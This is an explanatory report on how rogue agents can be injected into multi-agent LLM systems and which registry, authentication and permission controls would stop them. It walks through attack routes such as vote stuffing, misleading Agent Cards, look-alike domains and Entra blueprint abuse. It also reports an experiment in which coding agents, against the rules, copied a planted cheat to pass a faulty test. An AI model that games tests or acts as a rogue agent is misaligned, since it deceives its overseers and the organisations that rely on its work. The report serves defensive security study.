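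In systems built with the AutoGen framework, a single disruptive agent achieved the attacker's aim in 20–70% of cases, depending on the model and on how the agents took turns. Contradicting agents succeeded in 4–32% of cases and colluding agents in 0–34%. Scoring explains part of the colluding agents' lower success rate, because in some cases one agent completed its malicious task and the other failed, which counted as a failed attack. The honest agents did not provide much protection, since outright refusals were very rare in the collusion tests.

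*TAMAS* contains no vote. Its malicious agents had to disrupt a task or get a harmful action carried out, while a stuffed vote succeeds as soon as the system counts enough votes. The low scores for collusion therefore do not suggest that ten rogue voters would fail. (The benchmark also has an "impersonation" attack, but this is a user's false claim to be speaking for someone in authority, with no impostor agent.)

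*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a unanimous vote. Groups of GPT-4o agents had ten rounds to agree, and the honest agents varied in how stubborn or suggestible they were. A malicious member tried to prevent agreement, whereas Microsoft's attacker tries to force a particular decision. In one version the malicious member followed a hidden prompt, and in others it used a strategy learned from earlier interactions.

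An attacker would not need ten rogue agents against some systems, because their orchestrators accept a single agent's answer. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that 78 recorded runs (53.1%) failed to cross-check results before accepting them. In its example of this failure, though, no other agent misled the orchestrator, which skipped its planned searches and answered from its existing knowledge. The 53.1% therefore does not measure how often one rogue agent would succeed.

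A rogue agent might also change how honest agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that had to write programs but faced a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade cheating to pass it. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

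In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of agents cheated on the first problem, and three rounds later 30% did. When honest agents posted warnings, the rate reached only 12%. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so the planted agent did not cause all the cheating. The effect did not carry over to the networks' second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

This experiment had no attacker and did not test how an agent gets admitted, so it was not an injection experiment. The cheat was also unusually attractive because it was the only way to pass the test, and the networks ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. In a smaller experiment with several models, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

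However, the voting calculation assumes that rogue agents do not change honest votes, so it leaves out an effect that Vaid identifies. In one of Vaid's team experiments, showing agents a single cheat that the system had accepted raised cheating from 44% to 96%, and showing them three raised it to 100%. If honest voters can see a rogue agent's answer before they vote, one agent might shift several votes.

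### What the tests cannot show about real attacks

None of these studies documents a real attack in which an outsider's agent joined a multi-agent system. Unit 42 wrote that it had not observed its own technique, session smuggling, in the wild, but that statement does not cover other techniques.

The experiments cannot be used to estimate how frequently successful attacks occur. The number of successful attacks depends on how often attackers try, how often their agents are admitted and how often admitted agents achieve their aim. The published success rates mostly measure the last of these. If every admitted agent succeeded, 1,000 attempts would produce one successful attack if one agent in 1,000 were admitted, and 500 if half were. The published results are consistent with either figure.

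A malicious agent does have possible ways into commercial systems. Li and colleagues list ten commercial platforms that supported A2A by November 2025, including agent marketplaces run by Google Cloud and Oracle. Their list does not show how carefully each marketplace vets agents, or how many customers let an orchestrator choose agents from one without a person's approval.

A lack of reported cases would also be hard to interpret. In the Unit 42 and Keysight demonstrations, the user's original task went ahead as expected during the attack. A victim might notice missing data or an unexplained purchase without realising that another agent had caused it.

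## Which registry and authentication controls would stop it?

No single control would stop every kind of agent injection. Identity checks can keep out agents that the organisation never approved or that use another agent's name. They do much less against a malicious agent that someone gets approved through the normal process.

In a 2025 white paper, Bryan and colleagues briefly recommended that the whole system and each agent in it should ideally have a unique identifier, so that developers can give every agent its own permissions and keep an audit trail of which agent did what. They offered this as a defence against failures of impersonation, transparency and permissions, and didn't mention injection at that point. An impostor can also copy an identifier unless agents have to prove that their identifiers belong to them.

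Since 2026, Microsoft has advised developers to issue a credential when they create an agent and, in high-risk systems, to attach a verifiable identity claim to every message between agents. An orchestrator should not grant an agent extra permissions because of a role it claims for itself, or treat its place in the workflow as proof of identity.

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public directory of agents with verified identities. Huang and colleagues were working within OWASP's agentic security group and published the proposal in May 2025, a month after the white paper. The 2025 chapter on mitigations does not propose an agent registry.

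### How a new agent would join

Suppose a company wants to add an agent that checks invoices. A sound admission process, combining Microsoft's advice with the steps in the ANS proposal, might go as follows.

First, somebody other than the developer reviews and approves the agent's code, instructions and settings, so an attacker who controls one developer's account can't add an agent alone. The reviewer may still approve a malicious change without understanding it. A malicious instruction can be one sentence of ordinary English, and an agent that misbehaves only when it receives a particular question will look normal in most tests.

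The company then names an owner responsible for the agent, so investigators know whom to ask about it and the company knows which agents to review when an owner leaves. The owner has to confirm the registry entry, because otherwise an attacker could enter a colleague's name.

Next, the agent gets a registry entry with a unique name. If the registry rejects names already in use, nobody can register a second "security_agent", though a similar name such as "security-agent" may still get through. The registry also doesn't stop unlisted agents unless the software that delivers tasks blocks them.

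The agent also needs a credential. Its host generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. Under the ANS proposal, a registration authority checks the application, and a certificate authority issues a certificate linking the public key to the agent's name. The agent can then sign data with its private key, and anyone with the certificate can check the signature. A valid signature proves only that the signer has the private key, so a thief who stole the key could also produce one.

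The agent's owner signs its Agent Card in the same way, and the orchestrator checks the signature before using the card. This proves who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its description of the agent is true. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest testing agents' claims too. For example, the registry could send a text with a known sentiment to an agent that claims to analyse sentiment. That would expose an incompetent agent, but a malicious one could pass the test and misbehave later.

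The company also limits the agent's permissions. The invoice agent may read invoices but not pay them, so a mistake earlier in the process does less damage. Once the agent is running, it signs its messages so an outsider can't forge or alter them unnoticed.

Finally, the company needs a way to revoke the agent's certificate when it retires the agent or discovers a problem. Revocation works only if other agents check whether a certificate is still valid.

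An insider who takes a malicious agent through this whole process will get it a unique name, a valid certificate and a correctly signed card. The agent will then pass all later identity checks, because it is the one in the registry and a signature only proves where something came from, not whether its author had good intentions.

### Signed cards are optional in A2A

Version 1.0 of the A2A specification lets developers sign Agent Cards but does not require them to. An orchestrator that accepts unsigned cards gains little protection from checking the signed ones, because an attacker can leave the signature off. An operator can close this gap by rejecting unsigned cards and deciding in advance whose signatures to accept.

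Signing agent cards would not have prevented most of the card attacks researchers have demonstrated, because the rogue agent's developer wrote the misleading card and could have signed it. Signing is more useful against someone who alters a genuine card or publishes a copy in another organisation's name.

### The Agent Name Service

In the 2025 version of ANS, an agent's name included its communication protocol, main ability, provider and version. Huang and colleagues recognised that people might register names they had no right to. They suggested that ANS might need a governing body like ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names.

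Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system around domain names in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*. A registration authority checks that an applicant controls a domain, issues a certificate for a specific version of the agent and records the registration in a log designed to reveal any later alteration. Before connecting to an agent, a client can check only the agent's certificate, add a check through the domain name system, or do both and consult the log. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper towards a possible standard, and this version expired on 15 October 2026.

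Courtney and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker sets up a fake invoicing agent at a domain that resembles the supplier's. The fake has a valid web certificate, because the most common type proves only that its holder controls the domain.

The minimum ANS registration would not solve this problem by itself. It requires a domain, a version number, at least one address for the agent and a certificate request, all of which the owner of the look-alike domain could provide. Evidence of the legal organisation behind an agent is optional. The payment agent would be safe if it already had the supplier's real domain, or if it required the optional evidence and checked it against the supplier's records.

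Under the ANS draft, registration establishes who an agent is, while outside auditors and reputation services judge whether it is well run or well behaved. The certificates record the version the owner declared but don't verify which code is running. The draft lists checks on running code as future work.

GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, has deployed a version of ANS. On 20 November 2025, it announced that developers could use its programming interface to build and test integrations (GoDaddy, 2025). It later introduced a registry through which users can verify who owns an agent's domain. According to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*, registered agents receive an "ANS-verified" badge, which GoDaddy says helps users tell vetted agents from potentially malicious ones. If the badge confirms only domain ownership, users may trust it too much, because a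 malicious agent can have its own domain.

On 23 June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced its "intent to launch" ANS as an open standard. Executives from Cloudflare, Cisco and Salesforce voiced support. According to the announcement, users will be able to verify an agent's permissions and check whether its code has changed. That goes further than the April draft, which can show that an owner registered a new version but not that an owner changed the code without registering it.

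### One attacker with ten votes

Microsoft's ten rogue voters are an example of a Sybil attack, in which one attacker gains influence by creating many identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur showed that a network cannot realistically rule out such attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities.

Authentication alone doesn't help, because each of the ten agents can have a unique name, its own certificate and a correctly signed vote. The system could verify which agents had voted, but it could not detect that one person controlled all ten. Huang and colleagues address the problem in a single line, advising that registration should make fake identities difficult or costly to create.

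Tying votes to accountable owners is a stronger defence. In the earlier example of fifteen independent honest agents, ten rogue votes raised the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 87%. If each honest agent has a different owner and each owner gets one vote, the attacker's ten agents share a single vote. That makes sixteen votes, with nine needed for a majority. The attacker needs eight honest votes, the same number as without an attack, so the chance returns to 5%.

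This rule fails if one team owns all fifteen honest agents, as it might inside a single company, because the team and the attacker would then have one vote each. A fixed list of voters would work better there, with any addition needing approval from someone who doesn't own the new agent.

The owners also have to be real people or organizations. Under ANS, someone who controls one domain can create many agent names beneath it, and ten domains cost little. The registry records who controls each domain, which could help a vote counter group agents by owner, but an attacker might register the domains under different names. Checking owners against employment records or company registers makes extra votes harder to get.

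### Which controls fit which attack

The first three cases below are Microsoft's hypothetical examples, and the fourth resembles the attacks researchers have tested. "Would stop it" assumes that the control works as intended and the attacker can't change it.

| Case | What would stop it | What would not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker adds an agent in the system's code | Independent review that catches the change; refusal to run any agent without a credential that somebody else must issue | Unique names; signed Agent Cards, since the agent may not need a card |
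| An attacker adds ten voters | A fixed list of voters; a limit on votes per verified owner | Unique identifiers, valid certificates or signed votes, because all ten agents can have them |
| An attacker adds a second "security_agent" | A registry that rejects duplicate names; delivery of tasks only to the holder of the original agent's key | An audit trail that records only names; trust based on position in the workflow |
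| An outside agent has a misleading card | A list of approved suppliers that excludes the agent; a rule that people, not the orchestrator, choose outside agents | A valid signature on the card; proof that the agent's developer controls its domain |

In the first case, how well authentication works depends largely on who issues the credential. If the deployment software automatically gives one to every agent in the code, the planted agent gets one too.

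### When the identity system is the way in

An attacker may also use the identity system itself to add agents. Many organisations manage accounts and permissions through Microsoft Entra, which Entra Agent ID extends to AI agents. The first part of Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that each agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template that also holds the credentials for all the agents created from it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes the same division, in which the blueprint has the credentials and the individual agents have the permissions.

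Keeping credentials in the blueprint means an attacker can't take over an agent by adding a credential to it directly. But anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint gains control of every agent based on it. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each organisation that uses it, so a supplier with 20 customers could control as many as 5,000. If an attacker breaks into the supplier, the customers' agents are at risk even if the customers have made no mistakes.

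Datadog compares this risk to the Midnight Blizzard attack, which did not involve AI agents. In that attack, a compromised application in one organisation's Entra system led to high-level access in another's. In Datadog's own test of the agent version, a compromised blueprint led to the full takeover of a second organisation's system. In Microsoft's terms, taking over existing agents this way is agent compromise, and using the blueprint to create new malicious ones is agent injection.

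Administrators' permissions can be another weakness. Microsoft created an administrator role meant to manage only agents and related objects. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (Silverfort, April 2026) reported that someone with only this role could also take over other software accounts.

*BluePhishing* (November 2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes a way to add new agents to an organisation without stealing a password. The attacker persuades somebody to approve an outside blueprint on a genuine Microsoft consent page, and can then create agent identities inside the victim's organisation. Proofpoint notes that Entra's agent identities closely resemble Entra's older system for applications and share many of the same opportunities for abuse.

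BluePhishing is known only as a demonstration, not as a criminal campaign. Antipov's *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (2026) reports that Proofpoint had tested the technique only in an experiment and that there was no evidence of its use in real attacks. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) also describes it as a demonstration by researchers, although the headline of Fadilpašić's TechRadar article, *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (2026), suggests that criminals already use it. Proofpoint told Microsoft before publishing the details.

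In Proofpoint's demonstration, the victim's own identity system accepted new agent identities from outside, a stage that most agent injection experiments skip. These identities could read information about the organisation's users and groups. However, an agent identity is an account and may not be a working member of a multi-agent system. The test did not establish whether an orchestrator would give such an agent any work or whether another agent would trust it.

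### How defenders can respond

Proofpoint advises organisations to restrict who can approve outside blueprints, examine the permissions a blueprint requests and watch the logs for newly created agents. Controlling the first approval is especially important because, according to Antipov, Entra automatically lets an approved blueprint create agents, and the organisation cannot later withdraw that permission. Antipov also reports that Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026, which would give attackers more opportunities.

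The last part of Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) recommends that companies recreate an outside supplier's blueprint in their own system where possible, so that they control the credentials. It also advises them to limit who can change blueprints and to replace password-like secrets with certificates or other stronger credentials. Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, adds that every agent should have an expiry date and a sponsor who is answerable for it. The expiry date would eventually remove a rogue agent even if nobody had noticed it.

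These measures take time. If a company has 200 agents, each agent changes once a week, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews alone would take 50 hours a week, more than one person's full-time job. ANS also requires a new registration after every code change. Without special tools, even a one-line correction would need new keys, a new certificate and new domain records. Courtney and colleagues propose software that reduces this to a single command. That would save a lot of work, but if the command runs automatically, an attacker who can change the code may get a valid certificate before anyone reviews the change.

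Strict admission rules also remove some of the benefit of open systems such as A2A, where an orchestrator can find and use an unfamiliar agent at short notice. A company that builds all its own agents loses little by using a fixed list, but one that depends on a marketplace would have less choice or have to spend more on checking suppliers. Microsoft says authentication between agents is difficult to add to a finished system and costs substantially less to build in from the start, though it gives no figures.

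### Once a rogue agent is inside

Limiting permissions can restrict a planted agent even when nobody has recognised it as malicious. If the agent cannot open customer records, it has to get them from another agent, so the agents that can open them should check whether the user behind a request is entitled to the answer. Otherwise the rogue agent could obtain the records by asking. Permissions don't offer comparable protection when agents vote, because the rogue agents have permission to vote.

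Bryan and colleagues also recommend writing important parts of the workflow in ordinary code, so that no agent can skip them. If every answer has to pass through a program that removes restricted data, a rogue agent can't send the user an unfiltered answer. Fixing steps in code takes away some of the flexibility that makes agents useful, and Bryan and colleagues leave each system's developers to decide how much to give up.

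Logs can show which agent produced an answer, who approved that agent and what it read. If somebody has set up an alert, some signs of injection would be easy to spot, such as a panel that grows from 15 voters to 25 overnight, but others may not appear in the records at all. In Proofpoint's tests, Entra did not show the permissions that agents inherited from a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs points out that a customer cannot see the credentials attached to an outside supplier's blueprint. The customer's sign-in logs can reveal that the blueprint uses a password-like secret, but only after somebody has used that secret to log in.

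When a company finds a rogue agent, it can disable the agent and revoke its credential, but this does not undo what the agent did. Other agents may have stored its false answers in memory or acted on its instructions. An audit trail that identifies each agent separately lets investigators trace those answers and instructions and work out which decisions to reverse.
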